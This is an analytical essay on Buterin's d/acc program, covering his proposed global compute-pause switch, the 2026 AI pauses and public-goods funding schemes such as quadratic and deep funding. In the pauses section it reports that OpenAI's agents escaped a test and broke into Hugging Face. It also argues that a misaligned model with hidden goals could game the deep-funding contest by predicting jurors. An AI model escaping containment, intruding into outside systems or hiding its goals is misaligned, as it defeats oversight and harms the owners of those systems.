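Buterin set his goal at 90–99% partly so that nobody would have to force small countries to take part. This is reasonable for countries with hardly any AI chips, but a country with more gains by refusing to join a deep pause.

A country with 5% of the world's compute might refuse to join the pause and keep all of it running. Before the pause, the other countries together have 19 times as much. If they cut their compute by 90%, they still have nearly twice as much as the hold-out. If they cut it by 99%, the hold-out has more than five times as much as all of them together. The deeper cut is better at stopping an AI that runs in the participating countries, but it also gives the hold-out a lead it could not have built by itself.

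In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said the worst kind of AI progress would be a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies compute by 100, because whoever made it first could find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over. If a pause cut compute by 99%, anyone who ignored it would have the same 100-fold advantage over rivals who complied, without discovering anything.

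The pause therefore has to include every country with a large stock of chips, above all the United States and China. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. That is plausible for developing new models, but it is less reassuring if China already has a powerful model and enough chips to run many copies.

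Governments would also need to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, would require advanced chips under American export controls to include a way to verify their location. This would also help inspectors look for hidden data centers during a pause, although it would not turn the chips off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a stronger version, in which the license signal stops when someone moves a chip to a forbidden country. Another control, refusing service to cloud customers who break the rules, is already usable according to the survey, but those customers can move to a provider in a less strict country or buy their own machines.

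### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each year they need only a third as much as the year before. After two years, 10% of the original compute could do 90% of what all of it did before, and 1% could do 9%. Efficiency gains would therefore offset almost all of a 90% cut in compute by the end of the two years Buterin proposed, and would offset a 99% cut after about four.

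A pause would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the real decline would be slower than this example suggests. But the direction is clear and consistent with Buterin's expectation that laptops would catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. He admitted that both liability and the pause "have holes in them".

### Harm to ordinary users

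Sparing consumer hardware would protect people's laptops but not most of the AI they use, which runs in data centers. During a pause, they would lose chatbots, translation and other services that depend on industrial chips. Scientists would also lose the use of these chips for modeling the weather and climate. Because the signature is the same for everyone, the three bodies could not make an exception for a hospital, or for a team using AI to find security holes before an attacker does.

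*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* rejects a full shutdown because many threats do not require one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes chips that can slow AI calculations without slowing others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* recommends keeping AI and other computing in separate data centers, so that unplugging one does not affect the other.

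More than two dozen researchers proposed another solution in October 2026. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are useless in practice for training new ones. Developers would stop training frontier models for perhaps ten years, but people could keep using the models they had. The researchers think this could work because a few companies with near-monopolies control much of the chip supply.

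This is clearly better for ordinary users than Buterin's switch, and it would be easier to sustain for long because people would lose only future improvements. But it addresses a different emergency. If an existing model starts to attack computer networks, chips that run existing models will run that one too, unless they also check which models have approval, a feature Holliday said designers could add. Buterin wanted to weaken an AI during a fight, which required stopping chips from running models as well as training them.

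### A global off switch in a decentralized program

Giving three organizations the power to turn off the world's industrial AI appears to fail Buterin's own test for d/acc tools, because people would have to trust whoever runs those organizations.

Buterin's design does not let the three bodies see what a chip is doing or direct its work. No single body can keep the machines running, and even all three together cannot reserve AI for their allies. A dictator who captured one of them could shut off industrial AI for everyone, including himself, but could not use the switch to give his own army an advantage. This is much less dangerous than putting one international body in charge of superintelligence, a plan Buterin had rejected in 2023.

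Still, a body can profit from a threat without carrying it out. Its officials could demand money or political concessions in return for next week's signature, and the threat would become more effective as hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on AI. Buterin's claim that an unused switch does little harm is fairly convincing if AI is used to write emails, but this leverage makes it less convincing if AI runs the electricity grid.

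The scheme is best understood as an exception to decentralization that Buterin was willing to make in an emergency. It applies equally to everyone, an important part of his program, but it creates a central point of failure that Ethereum engineers would normally try to remove. He could reduce this problem by adding signers and requiring only a majority of them to sign. *Embedded Off-Switches* lists approval by several independent parties as future work, so how many signers there should be and how many must sign are still undecided.

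The pause conflicts less with his view that slowing technology "cannot work forever", since it would last only a year or two. Coinlive similarly reports, in an undated news item, that he considered a four-year delay to AGI worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, though he doubted that humanity could really choose the slower path.

However, ending the pause could be dangerous. If factories kept making chips and total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a two-year pause would end with more than six times as much compute as when it began. The three bodies could not restore it gradually, because their signature works for all chips or none. Within a week, developers would go from at most a tenth of the original compute to more than six times the original amount. A version that let chips run at several speeds would be safer, and the research on licensing already includes chips that slow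 down instead of stopping.

### The pauses of 2026

The actual pauses in 2026 were much simpler. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports that in August the company halted much of its development work for two weeks after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security.

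These examples show that a company can stop without a treaty or a special chip, at least briefly. They also show the weakness of relying on companies, since OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and its rivals could keep working. 80,000 Hours notes that a company can lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay. In 2025 OpenAI had changed its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

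In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at competing companies, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to help build the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). This is close to Buterin's idea of acquiring the ability to slow down before deciding to use it.

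In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for slowing advanced AI. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the levels of international agreement he had in mind. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival countries test models before release, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agreed but, according to ynet, insisted that controlling the pace did not mean stopping.

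The plan drew criticism in both China and the United States. ynet reports that the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War tactic for holding China back. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, told the companies that if they were serious about slowing down, they should do it without asking permission. The Chinese complaint supports Buterin's insistence on equal limits, since Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate first. But equal limits may not be enough, because a country that is behind can still see a pause as a way to keep it behind.

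Others proposed much longer delays than Buterin's one to two years, and did not make them conditional on a warning sign. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Later that year, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted by Common Dreams, called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

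The United States had also shown in June that a government could act suddenly against a single model, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed this as proof that governments can pause AI, though he thought the reasons were bad and the execution clownish. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, worried that such improvised action looks selective and vengeful. This concern is a good argument for Buterin's shared signature, which cannot single out one company.

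### Buterin's later statements on slowing down

Buterin had opposed a rush to superintelligence before he proposed the soft pause. DailyCoin's *Why Ethereum’s Vitalik Wants AI To Develop at a Slower Pace* quotes a post from May 2024 in which he called superintelligent AI very risky and added, "No $7T server farms plz". He was responding to a report that Altman wanted to raise $7 trillion. He objected to the scale but did not propose a policy in the post.

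In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers. According to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2025), Buterin argued that policymakers and engineers should focus on an emergency pause button that could cut computing power by 90–99%, rather than on slowing AI immediately. He also wanted them to distinguish huge data centers from small or decentralized systems. The proposed cut was the same as in January, but if this summary is accurate, he had weakened the condition and now recommended building the pause button without first asking whether liability had failed.

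Eleven months later he supported slowing the growth of computing power without waiting for a warning sign. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 28 of which would restrict construction if passed. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that on 8 November Buterin objected to the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement behind the measures, and wrote that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good".

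He said that his case did not depend on "doomer arguments". He argued that the delay would be short, because better algorithms would let today's data centers do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He thought the world needed that time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks. He also expected that slowing AI by a year would slow scientific research by much less than a year, because many things besides AI hold research back.

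This differs from Buterin's positions in January 2025, when he would have considered a pause only if liability proved too weak, and in December 2025, when he preferred an emergency switch to a construction halt. It is also much milder than the soft pause, since existing data centers would keep running and nobody would need a special chip or three international signatures. His point about algorithms implies that the slowdown would sacrifice little, but also that it would gain no more than about two years.

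Local restrictions also do not put companies on the equal footing he had asked for in 2025. A company that cannot build in one county can build in another county or country. If enough companies do so, the restrictions will move data centers without slowing AI much.

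## Cryptocurrency's role and the funding of open-source defense

Slowing AI would help Buterin's program only if people used the extra time to build defenses, and someone would have to pay for that work. In the 2025 essay he hoped the cryptocurrency community would find better ways to fund projects that nobody owns. In 2023 he had presented crypto mainly as a set of tools for cyber defense.

### Crypto in the two essays

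In 2023, Buterin emphasized blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs. He compared a blockchain to a "shared hard drive". People can use one to save and send money without relying on a bank that might change its rules. A website can use one to discourage spam, for example by asking each new account for a small deposit, which costs an ordinary user little but adds up for a spammer with a million accounts.

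Zero-knowledge proofs can stop fake accounts without requiring a deposit. A modern passport contains data that the issuing government has signed digitally. The holder's phone can prove that the signature is valid without showing the data, and can add a code calculated from the passport and the website's name. The same passport always gives the same code on that site, so nobody can use it to register twice. The code is different on other sites, so they cannot match codes to track a person. A government could still create fake accounts by issuing passports to thousands of people who do not exist.

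Zupass, an app from the Zuzalu gathering, applied a similar idea to membership and tickets. Hundreds of residents used it in 2023, and thousands later used it for tickets at an Ethereum conference. Users could prove they were residents or ticket holders, or vote in polls, without giving their names.

In *d/acc*, Buterin described four connections between crypto and the d/acc program, though he acknowledged that biosecurity and brain-computer interfaces seem far from anything crypto people normally discuss. Crypto's values, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, are the ones d/acc extends to other technologies. Crypto users like trying new things together, so they can test tools that only work for groups. Crypto also supplies tools, including the blockchains behind many of the largest prediction markets. Its developers need the same secure software and hardware as everyone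 else.

The shared work on security is the strongest of these connections. A wallet developer has an immediate reason to pay for formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, because one bug can cost users all their money. A hospital could later use the same methods to defend against hackers or a hostile AI. The argument about early users is weaker. At Edge City, a gathering in Chiang Mai, people used an app called Cursive to find shared interests while keeping the rest of their data encrypted. But people who travel to Thailand for such an event are unusually willing to try new software, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that a whole city would use a pandemic-warning app.

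The changes widened crypto's part in the program, even though Buterin admitted that most of d/acc lies outside crypto. Some of the four roles dated from 2023, when he called blockchain communities a good testing ground for voting tools and offered d/acc to blockchain advocates as a broader story than one about hyperinflation and banks. The main addition was the funding of public goods, which he gave its own section in 2025. In 2023 he had discussed Gitcoin's grants mainly to show how badly decentralized groups handle punishment.

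### Why open defenses need subsidies

Companies usually recover the cost of an invention by controlling it. A vaccine maker can patent its product or keep the manufacturing process secret. With the open designs Buterin wanted, a competitor could copy a vaccine without paying for the research. He wrote that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models".

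Suppose an open design for a cheap air sensor costs $1 million to develop and is worth $2 to each of 5 million people. The design is worth ten times its cost, but nobody would pay $1 million for a $2 benefit, and everyone can use the design without contributing. Economists call such projects public goods.

Some open-source projects make money, including several that Buterin's fund, Balvi, has supported. Buterin thought others would need continuing help. He pointed out that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-aging medicine are proprietary. In his view, the public trusts them less as a result, and people focus on which team will win an industry rather than on the more important question of whether the defenses will arrive before superintelligent AI.

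Buterin took seriously two criticisms of how governments and charities fund public goods. The first is that politicians have used public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning, and the second is that funders often choose whatever sounds virtuous or whoever knows the right people. He wanted a mechanism that would fund public goods about as accurately and fairly as markets fund private ones, and he has helped develop three with that aim.

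### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding adds money from a matching pool to small donations. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the formula sets its total funding at

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The matching pool pays the difference between this total and the donations. If the pool is too small, the organizers reduce every match in proportion. In this invented example, three projects each raise $100 from donors and share a pool of $5,000.

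| Donations | Total under the formula | Full match | Actual match from a $5,000 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,853 |
| 4 people give $25 each | $400 | $300 | $147 |
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The formula corrects the problem with the air sensor. Suppose each of 100 people gains one cent from every extra dollar a project spends. Together they gain a dollar, so the spending is just worthwhile, but no individual would give a dollar to gain a cent. With quadratic funding and 100 equal donors, a small extra gift raises the project's total by 100 times the gift, so each donor gains a dollar for every extra dollar they give, which is just enough to justify giving. The same is true of unequal donors. Each stops giving when another dollar is no longer worth it to them, and at that point their combined benefit from one more dollar of spending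 is exactly one dollar. This requires a pool large enough to pay every match in full, and donors who know what the project is worth to them.

Quadratic funding also requires each donor to use only one identity. Someone who splits $100 evenly among 100 fake accounts can turn it into $10,000 for a project. Zero-knowledge passports would make this much harder, although friends could still agree to fund one another's projects.

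Buterin accepted another common criticism, that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest in which projects spend their time campaigning and donors support apps they use rather than the obscure software those apps depend on. In 2025 Gitcoin distributed over $600,000 among 235 projects through quadratic funding. Nearly 10,000 donors gave a little more than $95,000, so each donated dollar directed about six dollars of matching money. With an average gift of about $10, few donors could have had much reason to study the projects first.

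In one round of Octant, another Ethereum program, an analytics dashboard called Grow the Pie received as much money as Protocol Guild, which represents the developers of all the main programs that run the network. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta cite this example in *Deep Funding* and write that such equality might be acceptable for small, one-time grants but not for millions of dollars a year.

### Retroactive funding

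Retroactive funding pays projects after they have proved useful. People can agree more easily on what helped last year than on what will help next year, and a proven project has less need to campaign. On Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, a limited group of expert "badge holders" chooses the winners. Gitcoin also tried the method in 2025. *GG23 OSS Program Mature Builders Retro Funding Results* reports that it paid $600,000 to 30 established projects, with a minimum of $10,000 each. The average was $20,000, compared with about $2,600 in matching money per project in the quadratic round.

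Buterin thought this reduced the popularity problem but made personal ties with the badge holders more important. Retroactive funding has two further problems for d/acc. A laboratory has to pay its scientists before the reward arrives, so it needs savings or an investor willing to bet on that reward. The value of a defense may also never become visible, because judges looking back won't see the outbreak that a good air filter prevented.

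### How deep funding works

Buterin designed deep funding to pay for the obscure projects that other funding mechanisms miss. One volunteer may maintain a dependency, a piece of code that thousands of other programs need in order to work, though the people who use those programs have never heard of it. Deep funding tries to trace credit from well-known projects back to such volunteers.

Jurors answer only comparative questions, such as which of two libraries contributed more to a program, and by how much. Buterin defended this choice by citing a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. He concluded that people are bad at valuing something in isolation and much better at local comparisons.

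Suppose, as an invented example, that someone gives $100 to a wallet app with three dependencies:

1. The organizers ask the jurors to compare the app's cryptography library with its networking library. The jurors answer that the cryptography library is four times as valuable.
2. Anyone may submit an AI model that assigns a share of the credit to every dependency, including those the jurors never considered. Two models enter.
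3. The organizers look for the mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Model A makes the cryptography library 2.5 times as valuable as the networking library, and Model B makes it 7 times as valuable. An equal mixture gives exactly 4.
4. Jurors also judge how much credit the app's own developers deserve. If the answer is 60%, the developers keep $60 and the dependencies share $40.

| Dependency | Model A | Model B | Equal mixture | Share of the $40 |
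|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography library | 50% | 70% | 60% | $24 |
| Networking library | 20% | 10% | 15% | $6 |
| Text-formatting tool | 30% | 20% | 25% | $10 |

The formatting tool gets $10, more than the networking library, although no juror looked at the tool. If both models overrate it, the jurors' one answer cannot reveal the mistake. In a real round, jurors answer hundreds of questions about randomly chosen pairs. Model builders do not know which pairs the jurors will see, so they have to take care with all of them. *Distilled Human Judgment* describes an early version that covered about 4,300 software projects with some 50–70 jurors.

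Buterin summarized the design as an open market of AIs as the engine and humans as "the steering wheel". *Distilled Human Judgment* goes further and presents it as a method of AI alignment, because only models that accurately predict human decisions gain any power. This claims too much, because a misaligned AI that understood the jurors well could also predict their answers, and the contest would reward it just as it would an aligned one.

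### What the rounds have produced

Buterin put $250,000 into the initial round. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding* gives the split as $170,000 for projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for models with open code. About a third of the money went to building the mechanism rather than the software it was meant to support.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examines 611 comparisons by 51 jurors from December 2024 to March 2025. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's core projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would agree about that often if every pair had a right answer and each juror independently found it three-quarters of the time. For more varied software further down the graph, jurors agreed 89% of the time. These results come from only 60 pairs of core projects and 28 pairs of other software, and jurors may also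 agree because they share the same prejudices.

Buterin had hoped that giving jurors few questions would let them think for a long time about each. The analysis found little sign that this helped. Jurors took a median of 2.8 minutes over core projects, and those who took longer did not give consistently different answers. Because nobody knows the projects' true value, the analysis cannot show whether the slower answers were more accurate.

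Jurors were much worse at judging how large the differences were. Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the software that jurors use, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that their median answer made one project five times as valuable as the other. In the single set of values that best fitted all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as the tool Remix. Combined with the other answers, this would have given Solidity about a quarter of the money. The organizers have since adopted a statistical method that limits the influence of extreme answers in the prediction market.

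Niemerg's new software gives jurors an AI-written summary of each project, which they liked, and recommends a winner and a ratio. Niemerg based the recommendation on rankings by David Gasquez, a successful contestant in related competitions, and instructed the AI to depart from them less than 10% of the time. The recommendation makes the task easier but weakens the check on the models, because jurors who follow it will tend to confirm models that agree with it. A better design would show the recommendation only after the juror has answered.

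The organizers had meanwhile changed the contest. Under the original rules, someone could enter many models and collect a prize if one scored well by chance. Yeung and her colleagues therefore proposed a prediction market, in which people bet on the value jurors would give a project if they evaluated it. A project could try to raise its own share by buying bets in its favor. But if it pushed the price of a claim to $1 and jurors later valued it at 80 cents, the project would lose up to 20 cents on each claim, and traders who had bet against it would profit.

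In a trial in late 2025, model builders bet more than $10,000 on predictions about 45 projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that of ten who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three lost a little. The organizers supplied about $44,000 so that traders could buy and sell, recovered about $38,000, and regarded the $6,000 loss as the price of the information. They wrote that the winning contest model divided funds among the projects, but elsewhere called the next round the first to distribute money, so it is unclear how much the trial paid out.

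That next round has $350,000 for 98 projects and their dependencies. When the organizers described it, the leading project, Foundry, had a 3.3% share, worth about $11,500 before it passed any on to its dependencies. Traders had bet only $1,500 by then, so the prices that would determine how the $350,000 was divided were based on very little trading. The round was still open, with final payments due after Gitcoin's following set of grants.

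A committee of three decides which jurors' answers count. One member, Devansh Mehta, also helps run the round, and the organizers manually added their own software to the list of projects eligible for funding. The organizers called the committee a stopgap, acknowledged that it has considerable power and asked for advice on its design. But Buterin had wanted to remove this kind of central control, and even honest trading cannot remove it if three people can change the result that traders are betting on.

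Finding jurors has been harder than finding models. Buterin helped publicize Niemerg's software when it opened to everyone in December 2025, but only about 20 people completed the full process over the next three months. Most of the useful answers came from people Mehta had contacted personally. Niemerg suggested requiring someone from each project to serve as a juror before the project could receive money. That would produce more answers from people who know the projects' software, though each would have a financial interest in the result.

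AI has been more useful for routine work. Niemerg used it to check 13,099 possible links between projects and their dependencies for roughly $10–15, and the maintainers he consulted mostly agreed with its top few choices. A model can also win the contest without examining the projects. The duemelin submission in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes fitting a model to the contest's existing answers and scoring formula instead of collecting outside information about the software.

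In a related experiment in 2025, teams used models to predict how Gitcoin would divide $1.5 million. Eleven teams entered within 36 hours. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best model had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. But the winning models relied on features such as a project's number of contributors, its past donations and the sentiment around it. They showed that AI can predict funding based on popularity. Those predictions are useful for spotting suspicious results, but they do not make the funding a better measure of a project's value.

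Buterin gave deep funding a mixed review in March 2026. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that he liked that it rewards merit and uses AI while leaving people in charge. But he thought it belonged to a "stable era", because it assumes that a large community will agree to put its money into one mechanism. In Coinlive's summary, he wanted mechanisms that still work without such agreement. This is a serious reservation about his own invention, because a formula for dividing money doesn't give people a reason to contribute it.

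### Balvi and the Shiba Inu windfall

The largest sums for d/acc have come from a much simpler source, Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency based on a joke about dogs. In 2021 its creators sent Buterin a huge amount of it as a marketing tactic. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* reports that he destroyed 90% of it, worth more than $6 billion on paper. He gave much of the rest to CryptoRelief, a fund for fighting Covid in India.

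CryptoRelief later returned $100 million to Buterin for research on Covid and other airborne diseases. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports that CryptoRelief added $90 million the following year. Balvi has funded Long Covid research, open-source vaccine projects, cheap rapid tests, masks and a system that searches public data for early signs of epidemics. It also gave the University of Maryland $9.4 million to study air disinfection, according to TechStory. Balvi is the clearest example of d/acc funding in practice because it requires grantees to work in the open.

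The two CryptoRelief grants total $190 million. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* puts the amount distributed by Ethereum's public goods programs at over $150 million in six years. So one donor with a windfall has probably done more for biological defense than any decentralized mechanism. This supports Buterin's claim that open defenses need subsidies, but not his claim that communities can provide them without relying on a central figure.

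Buterin gave another large share of the Shiba Inu coins to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. He had expected the coins to sell for at most $10–25 million because there were too few buyers. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026), the gift was worth about $500 million. He had supported the institute for its broad plan to reduce such risks, but it later turned to cultural and political campaigns. In March 2026 he publicly questioned this approach and warned that political restrictions meant to improve biosafety could eventually lead to bans on open-source AI. He preferred to fund secure hardware and pandemic detection.

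Buterin helped fund an organization whose strategy he later came to doubt. He might have avoided this by attaching conditions to his donation, as he did at Balvi, but donors who impose many conditions keep the power that d/acc is supposed to spread.

### What Buterin wanted crypto to do for AI in 2026

At the start of 2026, Buterin said his goal for Ethereum was to build "the world computer" for a freer and more open internet (Roberts, 2026, *Ethereum has long talked a big game*). He wanted its applications to pass a "walkaway test", meaning that they keep running even if their developers disappear.

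In March, Buterin used the term "sanctuary technologies" for open systems that protect people from surveillance by governments and companies (Miller, 2026, *Ethereum's Future*). At a conference in Mumbai that month, he applied the same thinking to AI, calling for systems that are censorship-resistant, open source, private and secure. He thought AI models that people can run on their own machines had improved considerably, but that most open-source AI developers did not care much about privacy or security. He hoped Ethereum's community would package the models safely.

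This gives crypto a more specific role than any in the 2025 essay. Buterin's defenses against persuasion depend on people having AI systems that are loyal to them, and a private assistant on a person's own device is harder for a company to turn against its user. But privacy doesn't guarantee loyalty, because encrypting a user's conversations doesn't make the model's goals any safer, and a model with hidden goals would be just as misaligned on a laptop as in a data center.

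In May he described Ethereum as a "public billboard" for the coming era of AI agents. A public record that nobody can secretly alter could help agents from different companies check one another's commitments. This role is useful but modest, because the record can show that an agent made a promise but not whether the agent intends to keep it.

### The critics' case

Critics can make a strong argument that this funding is small compared with the cost of training AI models. The $350,000 in the current deep funding round is about 6% of the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3's unusually cheap final training run. Everything Ethereum's public goods programs distributed in six years would pay for about one and a half training runs at GPT-4's estimated cost of $100 million.

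Defenses do not have to match AI spending, however. A volunteer who maintains an important software library may need only a salary, and an air-filter study costs far less than a data center. Buterin also presented crypto's programs as preparation for much wider use in science and technology, so the better test is whether people outside crypto adopt them. There is little sign of this so far. The deep funding rounds have all concerned Ethereum software, where computers can list most dependencies automatically. Working out which earlier discoveries a vaccine depends on would be much harder. Gasquez thinks the approach could extend to scientific research, but he writes in *Deep Funding* that the dependency graph has not been needed so far, because jurors have directly compared every project's effect on Ethereum.

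Money has also become scarcer. In the discussion of the 2025 prediction contest, one participant had seen no demand for simulated funding rounds and thought the real test was whether anyone would pay for them. Mehta agreed that this was the hard question and said funding had "run dry" for the moment. Supporters are more optimistic, and *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+* describes a shift from feel-good charity to "provable mechanisms over unprovable vibes". The rounds publish their rules and much of their data, so outsiders can find faults that would stay hidden in an ordinary grant committee. But a transparent round can still make wrong judgments, and dwddao and colleagues still list the measurement of results among the unsolved problems.

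The complaint about insiders applies to Ethereum more widely. Roberts, who admires its idealism, writes that it still feels like a subculture in which cliques build obscure applications for one another. If the same few hundred people design the mechanisms, sit on the juries and receive the grants, the funding will still depend on personal connections, even if the software is decentralized.

Crypto's record of speculation and theft is a problem for the claim that it shares d/acc's values. By January 2026, the memecoin Dogwifhat had fallen 91%, Donald Trump's coin 93%, and $LIBRA, a coin associated with Argentina's president, Javier Milei, 99%. Buterin's biodefense money came from people who bought a coin with no obvious use, and some of them must have lost heavily. Cryptocurrency has also given hackers a convenient way to collect ransoms, which makes attacks on hospitals and companies more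 profitable. Buterin should count this against crypto when he weighs its effect on the balance between offense and defense.

He had replied to part of this in 2023, arguing that anyone who could break into enough wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money had stayed safe for more than a decade. He conceded that thieves had taken more than he would like. Because attackers have had such a strong incentive to break the cryptography, this record is fair evidence that it is secure. It is weaker evidence for the security of the exchanges, apps and habits around it, where ordinary users usually lose their money and where a hostile AI would probably look first.

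## Whether defenses are keeping pace with AI capability

Extra money and time help d/acc only if defenses are in place before an attack. Near the start of *d/acc*, Buterin listed what he considered a good year's progress. Researchers had advanced open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, more people recognized the value of healthy indoor air, and Community Notes was "continuing to shine". Prediction markets had had a breakout year as a source of information, and zero-knowledge proofs had come into use in government ID and social media. He also mentioned safer Ethereum wallets and open-source imaging tools for medicine and brain-computer interfaces.

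Later in the essay he wrote that such technologies must "come fast enough to be there to protect us" in a world with superintelligent AI. He did not say how fast that was, or how to tell whether a year's progress had been enough.

The advances on his list were also at very different stages. Community Notes was already correcting posts for the public, but recognizing the value of clean air doesn't protect people until filters are installed. Buterin could have made the list more informative by including a measure of protection for each item. The last column of the table below lists possible measures.

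| Technology | What Buterin reported | A possible measure of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source vaccines | Progress in development | Days from identifying a virus to vaccinating half a city |
| Indoor air | Growing recognition of its value | Share of indoor hours that people spend in rooms with clean air |
| Community Notes | Continued success | Share of a false post's views that come after the correction |
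| Prediction markets | A breakout year | How much earlier officials act on a warning |
| Zero-knowledge identity | Use in government ID and social media | Share of websites that accept a proof instead of a passport scan |

### Surviving and thriving

The 2025 essay adds a new axis, "survive vs thrive", to the chart of technologies, but no measure of whether defenses are keeping pace with AI capability. Buterin thought that decentralized defense alone would not make the world great, and that people also needed an idea of what to do with their safety. He argued that the science that keeps people alive is often closely related to the science that improves their lives.

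Some of Buterin's examples were medical. Viruses that linger in the body may help explain Long Covid and, if early signs are right, Alzheimer's disease, so research on them could help against both pandemics and aging. Cheap imaging tools could find small blood clots and cancers and help computers read brain activity. Outside medicine, he pointed to solar panels and batteries, which support economic growth and keep a town's lights on when the grid fails.

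The connections are plausible, but a longer list of useful technologies makes it easier to claim progress. Suppose d/acc's supporters track 20 technologies, five that are necessary to survive an attack and 15 that would improve ordinary life. If 12 of the 15 succeed and none of the five does, the supporters can report a 60% success rate even though everyone is as vulnerable to attack as before.

The new axis is more useful for predicting how quickly a defense will spread, because people have a reason to install a defense before an emergency if it also makes their lives better. Offices are more likely to buy an air cleaner to reduce sick leave this winter than to stop an engineered plague. Anti-aging drugs and better imaging should therefore count as progress in defense only if they lead to people being protected sooner.

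### Calculating the margin

The missing test compares dates:

margin = date the threat arrives + delay bought − date defenses are widely deployed

A positive margin means that the defenses are ready in time. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the start of 2031, the critics' date. Engineers finish designing an air-cleaning system at the start of 2028, and builders need seven years to install it in 90% of buildings. The defense is widely deployed at the start of 2035, four years after superintelligence arrives.

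| Case | Threat arrives | Delay bought | Defense widely deployed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause in AI development | 2031 | None | 2035 | −4 years |
| Two-year pause | 2031 | 2 years | 2035 | −2 years |
| Two-year pause that also slows installation by six months | 2031 | 2 years | Mid-2035 | −2.5 years |
| Two-year pause, with installation in four years | 2031 | 2 years | 2032 | +1 year |

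In the third case, the pause slows installation because it turns off some of the AI that builders and engineers were using. In the last case, faster installation gains three years, more than the pause itself.

Using the date of invention instead would give a margin of plus three years without any pause, even though hardly any buildings would have the system when the threat arrived. Supporters should also decide in advance what counts as "widely deployed", so that they can't lower the standard whenever a defense falls behind.

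Buterin's story of a city that easily defeats a pandemic is set in 2042. A defense ready that year would be 11 years late by the critics' dates. Buterin's own range of five to fifty years, counted from January 2025, runs from 2030 to 2075, so the defense would be between 12 years late and 33 years early. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, and its society has already stopped two earlier outbreaks, so its defenses must have worked for some time. But it is the closest he came to giving a date for biological defense, and it fits long timelines much better than short ones.

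The same threat can also arrive at different times from different actors. A company may develop an AI with a dangerous ability years before a criminal can run one like it at home, so a defense that comes too late for the company's AI could still be ready in time for the criminal's.

### How quickly powerful AI reaches home computers

Buterin thought whatever a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. Recent measurements suggest that AI capabilities reach consumer hardware sooner than that. In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

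Other estimates cover open-weight models of any size, which anyone can download, though the largest need more than a home computer to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Even doubled, a four-month gap would be eight months, far less than five years.

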